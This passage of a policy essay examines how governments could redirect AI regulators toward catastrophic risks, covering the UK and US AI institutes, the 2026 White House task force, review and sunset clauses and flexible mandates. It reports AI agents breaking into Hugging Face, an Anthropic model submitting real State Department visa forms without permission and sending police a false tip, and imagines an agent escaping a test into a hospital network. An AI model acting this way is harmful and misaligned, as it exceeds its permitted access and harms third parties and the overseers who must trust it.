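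The same study found that agencies which rewrote their missions a year before Congress changed their governing law were about seven times as likely to close. Those that rewrote theirs afterwards were less likely to close than other agencies. Congress may punish agencies that act first, or agencies in trouble may be the ones that rewrite their missions early. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, is an example of the danger. Many Republicans resented its expansion into subjects such as health care, and they abolished the office in 1995 after winning control of Congress.

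An agency's accounts also show its priorities more reliably than its mission statement does. The law widened the stockpile's mission, but its purchases stayed concentrated on two diseases.

### Who would defend today's AI rules

The rules against discrimination and unsafe products already have beneficiaries, or soon will. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, which creates work for auditors. The EU's AI Act relies on technical standards written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and consultants will sell advice on meeting them. Civil rights and privacy groups gain legal grounds for complaints. Large companies can gain too, because compliance costs take up a smaller share of their revenue. A €500,000 bill is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in €1 billion a year, and 5% for one that takes in €10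 million.

A redirection would hurt some of these groups more than others. Suppose a government moves half of its AI inspectors to frontier models but leaves the discrimination law in force. Employers would still have to pay for audits, so auditors would lose little, at least until employers noticed that checks had become rarer. Rights groups would lose at once, because they rely on inspectors to investigate their complaints. Auditors would therefore probably fight hardest against repeal of the law, and rights groups against the transfer of staff.

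In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, objected to the loss of work on bias, but the government went ahead.

The members of the European Parliament who protested that the EU's draft Code of Practice neglected fundamental rights had no more success. In November 2025 more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions signed a letter against the Digital Omnibus, but lawmakers still delayed the high-risk duties.

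Rules that have not taken effect are especially hard to defend because few people earn a living from them yet. Colorado passed a law on AI discrimination in 2024. Dozens of local startups and small businesses told the governor and legislature they were worried about it, and the governor shared their concern, according to a Cato Institute paper. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. The companies that expected the law to cost them money had already organised, while job applicants who might one day be treated more fairly could hardly know who they were.

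Existing state laws had stronger defenders in the dispute over the proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. Forty state attorneys general, who enforce many of the laws at stake, wrote to Congress against the ban in May 2025, before the Senate removed it.

Frontier safety has begun to gain its own supporters, including companies that the rules would cover. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and both techUK and OpenAI favour stronger government testing bodies. This support makes it easier to shift regulatory capacity toward catastrophic risks, but it may last only while large developers can comply cheaply.

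These cases suggest that the defenders of AI rules on present harms are weaker than Emergent was, partly because most of them don't depend on a government contract. Shifting priorities would probably bring protests and some delay, but not the kind of resistance that kept one vaccine funded for a decade. Resistance could grow once the high-risk duties apply and thousands of people work in compliance.

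### Would a catastrophe agency stay on its target?

Dean Ball, who wrote with Ramakrishnan about regulating companies instead of models, raised the reverse problem in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. His 2024 essay *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* argued that an agency created to prevent AI catastrophes would end up policing ordinary uses of AI. His example was the Frontier Model Division, an office that California's SB 1047 would have set up to receive developers' safety certifications.

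Ball assumes that AI will threaten the income of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers over the next ten or twenty years, and that regulators respond to pressure from such groups or from politicians who depend on them. Both assumptions seem reasonable.

He then imagines working at the new division. If terrorists use AI to attack a water plant, the FBI and the state attorney general will take over. If nothing terrible happens, the staff will have little to do except file certifications, but they will want to prove their worth.

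Meanwhile, parents begin teaching their children at home with AI, or choose cheaper private schools that use it. Public schools lose pupils and some close. Teachers' unions are powerful in California, so legislators start asking whether the models are biased, follow the state curriculum or would tell a child how to make a bomb. The division has no authority over education, but it regulates the models and employs the state's experts on them. Its budget depends on those legislators.

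So the staff re-examine the certifications. They can easily find fault because the legal standard is vague and experts disagree about good safety practice. The division sends a stern letter, then perhaps a subpoena, and eventually the state sues. The legislature rewards the division with more staff and wider powers.

The bill would have made this easier. Its $100 million cost threshold applied only to new models. For adapted versions, it set a computing-power threshold that the division could change. Ball saw nothing to stop the division from lowering that threshold until it covered almost any AI product for schools or law firms.

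Ball's story is plausible because everyone in it behaves normally. The staff need only be anxious about their budget, not corrupt or power-hungry. The story also fits Biber's prediction that agencies favour work with visible results, since people can see a lawsuit over a school chatbot but not an averted pandemic.

But this account assumes that the agency has little to do. In 2024 Ball could say that the predicted dangers had not appeared. Since the Hugging Face break-in, a frontier regulator has had plenty of work.

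The European AI Office has nevertheless gained ordinary duties through the Omnibus, such as overseeing many chatbots. Ball was right that an office with expertise in models attracts other work involving them, but his explanation was less accurate, since the Commission itself wanted to centralise enforcement and the office was never idle.

Britain's institute, by contrast, dropped bias as a focus to concentrate on security. It has no power to fine or sue anyone, so a teachers' union would gain little by capturing it. This suggests that the pull Ball describes is stronger on agencies with enforcement powers, though two bodies are too few to establish that.

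Readers of the essay raised several objections, which Hyperdimensional published with Ball's answers. One reader pointed out that technology companies also lobby, and could make sure the division did nothing. Ball agreed that this was a serious risk, especially as the companies would have paid for the division's staff. Another reader compared the division to an army, which a country keeps even when nobody is invading. Ball replied that if catastrophic risks did appear, he would expect a new or existing federal agency to gain extra powers. That is plausible, but it assumes there would be enough warning for this to happen in time.

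The most important reply was that an agency might keep politicians from overreacting to a scandal. Suppose people trick a model into producing something racist and upsetting, and an interest group exploits it. An existing agency would make small concessions to look useful. Without one, politicians would write new rules in a panic, and those would probably be broader and worse. Ball called this concern reasonable but thought there were cheaper protections than a permanent agency. He preferred to leave narrow interventions to the attorney general and other law enforcement bodies because he did not want the state to employ people who only regulate advanced models.

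The events of June 2026 support the reader against Ball. The United States had no frontier regulator with legal powers when the government became alarmed about Anthropic's models. It used export controls, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. An agency with experience of the company might have found a narrower remedy. But the controls ended within weeks, whereas an agency could have lasted for decades, which favours Ball. So does California's example. The legislature removed the division from SB 1047 in August 2024, the governor vetoed the bill anyway, and a year later the state passed the milder SB 53. But no great scandal occurred in that year, so this is a weak test of what politicians do in a panic.

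Ball's mechanism can also pull an agency toward catastrophic risk. If a regulator of hiring software depends on legislators who have just read about escaped AI models, it has the same reasons to find something to say about those models. Whether this helps depends on how long the alarm lasts. Public fear fades, while a teachers' union will still be there when the next budget is set.

Suppliers defend a budget more consistently. The stockpile's mission widened, as Ball's theory would predict, but most of its purchases were still for rare attacks because Emergent's income depended on them. So a constituency can keep an agency's money on catastrophic risks, though perhaps the wrong ones. A contractor that tests AI models for bioweapons knowledge and sells only to the government would have the same reason to resist moving the money to tests for loss of control.

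## Who orders a redirection, and how long it takes

The groups that defend a regulator's budget are usually reacting to someone else's decision. Typically, an event changes what politicians worry about, and someone with authority over the agency issues an order. The agency's staff, the courts and the legislature then go along with the order or resist it.

The FBI's change after September 2001 followed this pattern, including the resistance in some field offices. Its 1998 plan was also an order, but no major event had prompted it, and it had much less effect.

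An order to redirect an agency can come from outside its chain of command. In the greenhouse gas case, it came from the Supreme Court, against the wishes of the agency's leaders. The source of the order affects how fast the change happens and how easily a later government can undo it. A minister can sign a memo in a day, while a legislature may need a year or more to pass a statute.

### Critical junctures

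Political scientists call some of these moments critical junctures. Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier made the idea prominent in 1991 with a book on how Latin American governments dealt with organised labour. In 2007, Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined a critical juncture more exactly, as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. Institutions normally limit what a minister can do. Those limits loosen during a critical juncture, then return in a form shaped by what she chose.

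"Relatively short" means short compared with how long the results last. If a government spends six months redesigning its AI bodies, the effects last 30 times as long as the juncture if the design survives for fifteen years, but only twice as long if the next government undoes it after a year. Capoccia and Kelemen also allow for junctures that end with the old arrangement restored, because leaders can have a real choice and still leave things as they were.

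The theory has two main groups of critics. Theorists of gradual change, such as Mahoney and Thelen, think it exaggerates the importance of crises, since institutions like the House of Lords changed greatly without one. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons argued in 2010 that conditions in a country before a crisis often determine its outcome. Regulatory capacity built for other purposes is one of those conditions.

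Capoccia thinks the debate over whether institutions change suddenly or gradually is somewhat beside the point, because scholars have documented plenty of both. He adds that whether a change counts as a transformation often depends on what one takes the institution's purpose to be. For example, someone who thought the British AI institute existed to test dangerous models would say that little changed in 2025, while someone who thought it existed to protect people from AI in general would say that it gave up half its job.

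### Britain drops bias

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its plans covered dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, and what it called societal impacts, including biased outputs and discrimination. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would be renamed and would drop its focus on bias. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse run jointly with the Home Office.

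No accident prompted this, and the cause seems to have been a change in politics. Labour had won an election the previous July, President Trump had returned to office in January, and three days before the announcement Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

The institute dropped less of its earlier work than the announcement suggested. Its May 2025 research agenda still included how AI systems influence people and how well society could cope with them. It also kept growing, to about 250 staff and £66 million a year in funding, before the government promised more money in October 2026.

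The institute also kept testing models, and by December 2025 it said it had tested more than 30 advanced ones. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable all list vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none that its American counterpart found. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

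Kyle could do this with a speech because the institute had no statute to amend, no licences to revoke and no firms that depended on its bias work for income. Most of its technical staff probably needed no retraining. The case shows how quickly a government can narrow a body that already worked on catastrophic risk, but it is weak evidence about turning a discrimination regulator toward frontier models, which would be a much larger change.

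### The American institute gets two new names

The Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute in the same week as the British one, and housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The institute's priorities changed before it was renamed. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it wanted from the institute's outside research partners, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias".

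In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He told it to look for national security risks in cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, to assess foreign models, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Both governments had now removed fairness from their body's remit while keeping weapons risks, and on paper the two bodies had rather similar targets.

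La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, reports that the American center's $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The two outlets probably counted the budgets differently, but on either count the United States, which has most of the frontier developers, spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

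The American center also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign four days after he took over. Some officials attributed the request to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center in the meantime. Raman was still running it in November.

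In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the White House had also made the center take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The center kept testing models internally. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

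The government had a body with hard-to-find experts and roughly the right target, but it started a rival process in the security agencies. This is the reverse of the worry that an old regulator will block a better one.

The center was renamed a second time after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute and puts no duties on companies. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one, it could change which products existing AI laws cover, which would matter much more than the new name.

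Some technical work continued under all three names. In February 2025 the institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations. The government chose chemistry as the first subject, and the resulting set of 600 questions, called DualChem, came out in late October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about two thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

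Two name changes, a change of mission and the loss of several directors did not stop a project on weapons risk. But the project took 20 months to produce its first test, and FedScoop does not report how much of that time was due to the upheaval.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

The executive order behind the publication halt, EO 14409, was a response to what new models could do, particularly Anthropic's Mythos, which could carry out cyberattacks. It came on 2 June, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the later incidents cannot have caused it.

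Under the order, a small group of security agencies designed a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers whose models score above a threshold may be asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the design because the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that independent research centres already under contract to the Pentagon check the assessments.

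*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that officials had finished the framework on time, about two months after the order. It covers only hacking, and no company has to take part. In September, CBS News (2026) found that the White House still had not published the framework.

The incidents do seem to have prompted the one-page accord that Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the companies' promises, including controls to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, an internal team to check that the controls work, and an outside auditor. An independent committee is to oversee this work. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have since said they will have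 the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and that the committee will meet by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will check compliance.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. It has 120 days, until around February 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is a vice chair, so he helps write advice on how to regulate OpenAI and Anthropic while his agency is investigating them.

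Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, expects AI rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how his old agency and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also quotes Democrats in Congress who doubt that a task force can replace enforceable safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

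Five days after the announcement, the force made its strongest demand. Anthropic had told it about incidents in which the company's models used government and other systems without permission. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the copy would not load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

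*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the force's full response. The force said companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm, a process it called "not optional." It did not cite a law or specify the consequences for companies that failed to report.

There is good reason to doubt that the demand is legally binding. The force's charter, adopted a few days later, proposes to examine whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of breaches, which suggests that they aren't already. A company might still comply, because the government is a large customer and can impose export controls, as Anthropic learned in June. But this is pressure rather than a legal duty, and a company could not easily tell in advance what it must report or by when.

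At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a way for companies to report. The next day NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. The force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

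A month later Michael reported progress on national standards for these reports, but he had not finished them. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* adds that members discussed how to let banks, energy companies and emergency services report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share data on digital threats. Congress passed it with human hackers in mind, but it applies equally when the hacker is an AI agent. It was due to expire that December unless Congress renewed it, so the government could lose an existing tool while designing a new one.

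The Justice Department changed direction too. In January 2026 it created an AI task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that a new task force has taken over that work and will also coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminal organisations and companies that misuse AI. It is too early to know whether the department's lawyers will spend more time on the deregulatory work or the security work.

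The incidents therefore redirected the attention of senior officials and some FTC investigators within three months. They also prompted work on a reporting channel. There is little sign yet that they redirected other parts of American capacity. No new statute gave anyone power to stop a release, and CAISSI had the same small budget and still no permanent director. If this was a critical juncture, the choices that would make it last had not been made by the end of 2026.

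### Moving the testers toward the White House

On 12 October CNA carried a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the center's leaders closer to where decisions were made.

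In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this could politicise findings on subjects such as bioweapons, or lead officials to soften results that embarrass the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, also thinks framing safety as national security brings secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

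Supporters of the move say being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer's account of the export controls on Anthropic gives this view some support, because good technical work had little influence under the existing arrangement. The center seems to have run its own tests days before the models went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on their technical capabilities, but the decision came out of a contest between advisers and business leaders who had influence with the president.

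Nobody has shown that officials altered a finding, but since the center stopped publishing, outsiders have had no way to tell. That makes the publication halt a bigger problem than the reporting line. Britain's institute is also close to its head of government and staffed partly from the intelligence world, and it still publishes. If the White House let the center publish again, critics would have much less to fear from the move, without supporters losing anything they have asked for.

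The supporters' prediction is easy to check, because the next budget would include more money if they are right. Prominence that depends on individuals can also disappear quickly. Trump named a new head for Cairncross's office in November, according to JNS's *Pentagon's Kirsten Davies to lead White House cyber office*, about six weeks after the plan for CAISSI staff to report to Cairncross became public.

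### Months against doublings

Whether three months is fast depends on how much AI improves in that time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes half of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the recent doubling time at about four months in publications from May and June 2026.

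If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. The table applies this formula to several of the changes described so far, using both the four-month rate and the slower long-run rate. The calculation assumes a steady rate, which may not hold.

| Change | Months taken | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on hacking tests to a finished framework | 2 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
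| Hugging Face break-in to the US demand for incident reports | 3 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| Hugging Face break-in to the force's report, if on time | 7 | 3.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Veto of California's SB 1047 to passage of SB 53 | 12 | 8 times | 3.6 times |
| Scale AI agreement to the first chemistry test | 20 | 32 times | 8.6 times |
| Adoption of the EU AI Act to enforcement powers over frontier models | 26 | 91 times | 16 times |

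An executive order can roughly keep up with this pace, but a statute cannot unless its drafters avoid tying it to the models that exist when they write it. The chemistry test is perhaps the most worrying row, because governments need to do this kind of technical work repeatedly, and by the time the test appeared, its makers were applying it to models far more capable than those that existed when they started.

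These factors do not measure danger. A model that can handle tasks eight times as long is not eight times as likely to cause a catastrophe, and progress in software may be a poor guide to progress in biology. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above about 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by spring 2026.

Still, the same arithmetic gives a rough warning time. If a government becomes alarmed when models can do tasks that take a skilled person a working day, and serious danger starts when they can do tasks that take a working month, task length has to grow from 8 hours to 160, or 4.3 doublings. The government would have about 13 months at METR's recent rate, 17 months at the four-month rate and 28 months at the long-run rate. METR's measurements would become unreliable early in that interval, so the government might not know how much time was left.

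OpenAI's risk levels suggest a shorter warning for hacking. In February 2026 the company treated a model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it named its first "Critical" model, GPT-6 Astra. A government that began responding at the first announcement had about seven months before a model reached Critical. This is a single case, and OpenAI sets the levels itself. Reaching Critical is also not in itself a catastrophe, since OpenAI restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities.

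If the average warning were seven months, and the need were equally likely to arise in any month, a change that takes three months would be ready in time in 65% of cases. One that takes a year would be ready in 18%, and one that takes three years in fewer than 1%. A government would then mostly have to rely on the people, powers and equipment it already had when the warning came, plus whatever it could order without a vote.

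Governments may also learn of incidents late. Anthropic's model submitted its first visa application in May, the company discovered the incidents in late September, and it told the State Department on 8 October. A duty to report immediately would have saved a week or two of those five months. Most of the delay came before the company knew, and shortening it would take better monitoring inside the company or inspectors who can look for themselves.

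## Legal designs that make later redirection easier

A government that gets only a few months' warning has to rely on laws already in force, so it matters how easily those laws can change. Drafters can schedule reviews, set expiry dates, let a regulator alter definitions, or write rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs.

### Scheduled review

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that practise what they call planned adaptation, which means committing in advance to reopen a rule and gathering new evidence for that review. Of the 32 initiatives they examined, five qualified. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept these promises. Some agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The highway safety agency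 studied its rules but did not seem to change them.

The most developed example is the U.S. programme of air-quality standards. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code requires the head of the EPA, who may also do so sooner, to review each standard every five years and revise it as appropriate. An independent committee of seven, including a physician and a state pollution official, must recommend changes and identify missing research.

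The reviews changed what the agency regulates as well as how strictly. It first limited visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres, then those under 2.5, as studies linked smaller particles to more illness. McCray and his colleagues doubt that this would have happened as readily without the reviews, partly because Congress paid for ten years of research to inform them.

The timetable has worked less well. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, a study by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, found that the agency missed 84% of its Clean Air Act deadlines, by 4.3 years on average. Several air-quality reviews began only after a court ordered them.

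Courts can order an overdue review only if someone sues. According to Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), reviews of the US air quality standards for ozone, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, lead and carbon monoxide were overdue in April 2026, but environmental groups were not suing because they expected to dislike the results. A review clause gives the decision to whoever is in office when the review falls due.

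A finished review is harder to undo. In 2024 the EPA cut the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Under President Trump the agency asked a court to throw out the new limit, and in June 2026 the judges refused (AP, 2026). But the agency had missed its deadline for naming the areas that exceed the limit, a step that would bring stricter controls on new factories there (National Law Review, *EPA’s Lower PM2.5 NAAQS Survives D.C. Circuit Review*, 2026).

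A five-year cycle is probably too slow for AI, so aviation may be a better model. The National Transportation Safety Board sends investigators to every civil air accident and studies near misses, which most AI reporting laws barely cover. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10s and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice. The board cannot change rules itself, but McCray and colleagues cite a finding that authorities have carried out over 80% of its more than 10,000 recommendations.

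Agencies seldom ask for planned adaptation. Officials worry about the cost, seeming to change their minds, and enforcing a rule that may soon be gone. Companies may prefer a bad but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. Where planned adaptation exists, someone outside the agency usually imposed it.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it. American states began adopting them widely in the late 1970s to get rid of agencies that had outlived their use. Texas, which reviews most of its agencies about every twelve years, has abolished around 40 and merged around 50 since 1978. Most agencies survive their reviews, but the bill that renews an agency often rewrites its powers. These rewrites are more useful for redirection than abolition is, because legislators have to reopen a statute they would never otherwise have found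 time to amend.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 shows how renewal tends to go. Congress gave 16 of its surveillance powers an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and set new dates for the other two. The government had used one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That power lapsed briefly in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme, and Congress renewed it only with a ban on bulk collection. Both powers expired in 2020 when Congress could not agree on renewal. The expiry dates gave critics a chance to limit the powers, but they needed a scandal to succeed.

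Expiry dates also let unrelated disputes threaten an agency's survival. In 2017 a dispute over other bills kept Texas legislators from renewing the state's medical board on time, and the governor had to call a special session to save it. An expiry date can also remove a tool just as it becomes useful for a new risk, as could happen to the American law that protects companies sharing data on digital threats.

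### Definitions that a regulator can change

Winter and Bullock use California's vetoed SB 1047 to argue that regulators, rather than legislators, should define "frontier model". The bill's $100 million cost threshold looked obsolete after DeepSeek's cheap training run. Changing it would have required a new bill, whereas an agency could have updated a regulation much faster.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was partly flexible, because a state agency would have set its threshold for computing power from 2027. But a new model also had to cost more than $100 million for the bill to cover it, and the agency could have adjusted that figure only for inflation. Even if the agency had cut the computing threshold to a hundredth of its original level, the bill would not have covered a new model that cost $6 million.

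As computing became cheaper, the cost floor would also have let developers train larger models without being covered. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year and inflation were 3%, the floor would rise with inflation to about $113 million after four years, which would buy 4.7 times as much computing as $100 million did at the start.

Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure startups. The passed bill also set a $10 million floor for adapted models, which partly answers Ball's worry that a regulator would keep widening its own reach. Legislators made a similar trade with SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns. One removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, from 2027 the state's technology department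 will recommend new definitions to the legislature each year. Opponents evidently understand the value of flexible definitions, so supporters may have to make concessions to keep them.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk, and designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. The Commission can also add uses to the high-risk list, but only within areas the act already names, such as employment and education. For example, it could add a new kind of hiring software, but not a new area for biological research.

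The act also requires the Commission to consider each year whether the lists of high-risk and banned uses need changing, and to report on the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. The first major amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came from a political campaign to simplify EU law, not from either of these requirements.

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating a threshold is enough, because the threshold may measure the wrong quantity. Some models improve when they get more computing power to work on each question, which a threshold for training compute does not measure. It is also unclear what counts as training. A developer may restart a failed run, or use one model to generate data for another, and regulators would have to decide whether to count that computing. Their sample statute instead covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose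 AI research. They expect this figure to need changing less often, and legislators would find it easier to understand.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

An if-then rule takes effect only when a stated condition is met. Legislators can debate it calmly beforehand, and companies bear few costs until it takes effect. If the condition is clear and no further action is required, the rule applies as soon as the condition is met.

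South Dakota passed such a law in 2005, banning most abortions if the Supreme Court ever allowed states to do so. It took effect the day the court did so, in June 2022. Congress created Medicare's Independent Payment Advisory Board in 2010 to propose savings whenever spending was projected to grow faster than a target. But projected growth stayed below the target, no president appointed any members, and Congress abolished the board in 2018. If spending had risen sharply in 2016, the duty to propose savings would have passed to the health secretary, because the board had no members.

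Dangerous abilities in a model are much harder to recognise than a court overturning a precedent, and they may appear during training, when developers are least able to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a dangerous result brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one. A trigger based on spending avoids this, since firms have to keep accounts anyway. A government that wants a capability trigger should probably have someone other than the companies do the testing, and require companies to give testers access whether or not they have found anything themselves.

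### What flexibility costs

Powers that are easy to redirect are also easy to misuse. Winter and Bullock describe a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. The same steps, such as excluding a company from defence supply chains or forcing it to change a model, might be right in a real emergency. Because such powers could be used either way, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals.

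Broad legal powers can be redirected toward protectionism. A 1962 statute lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, a term it defines broadly. In 2018 President Trump used it to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, including imports from allies, although his defence secretary had written that the armed forces needed only about 3% of American output. In 2025 he used the same law to put tariffs on kitchen cabinets. A power to restrict "unsafe foreign models" could similarly be used to protect domestic developers from competition, especially if they helped to define "unsafe".

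Courts may also reject a broad delegation. The US Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for delegating too much power since the 1930s, and it rejected such a challenge in 2025. The major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to authorise major powers clearly, is a more immediate danger, so drafters should state the power to change targets explicitly. The EU's treaties are stricter. They let the Commission amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law, so no clause could authorise it to turn a product-safety act into something else.

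Delegating authority narrowly is the simplest safeguard against abuse, but it limits legitimate redirection just as much. SB 1047's cost floor would have protected startups from an overreaching agency, but it would also have kept a sensible agency from covering dangerous models that were cheap to train.

Winter and Bullock rely heavily on legislative oversight, which works better in some systems than others. The European Parliament or the Council can block a Commission change to the AI Act's lists by objecting within three months. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber of Congress cannot cancel an agency's decision by its own vote. Congress has to pass a measure that the president can veto, and the president will often have wanted the decision.

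Independent evaluators make it harder to invent a justification. All five cases of planned adaptation separate the people who assess evidence from those who change the rule. But officials can ignore evaluators or get rid of them. In 2006 the EPA kept its old annual limit for fine particles against its scientific advisers' recommendation, according to a press release in Common Dreams (2011) from groups critical of the agency. In 2018 it disbanded an expert panel that had advised on its reviews (Congressional Research Service, *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*, 2020). Superiors can put pressure on an evaluator inside government, as critics of the plan to bring the American testing center closer to the White House fear. An evaluator outside government can run out of money, which is why the American reviews of nutrition standards now happen only when enough sponsors agree to pay.

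### One office, two mandates

Suppose a country with a parliamentary government sets up an AI office to deal with discrimination. The table gives two invented versions of its mandate. The spending threshold is the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest.

| Clause | Rigid mandate | Flexible mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent discrimination by software used in hiring, lending and housing | Prevent serious harm from AI, beginning with discrimination in hiring, lending and housing |
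| Who must supply information | Companies that sell or use such software | Those companies, and any company spending over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Changing what the office regulates | By statute only | By regulation, after an independent panel publishes its advice, unless parliament objects within two months |
| Use of staff | 400 audits a year | At least half the budget for discrimination; the office must follow the panel's advice on the rest or publish its reasons for refusing |
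| Dormant power | None | If the national testing body finds that a model can evade its developer's controls, releasing it requires the office's permission for the next 18 months |

In the office's third year, an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and breaks into a hospital network. Ministers decide that loss of control is now the more urgent problem.

Under the rigid mandate, the office cannot demand the developer's records, because the company sells no hiring software. Its staff are also busy meeting the audit quota. Ministers need a new statute to change this, which might take a year even if parliament hurries. In the meantime, all the inspectors keep working on behalf of job applicants.

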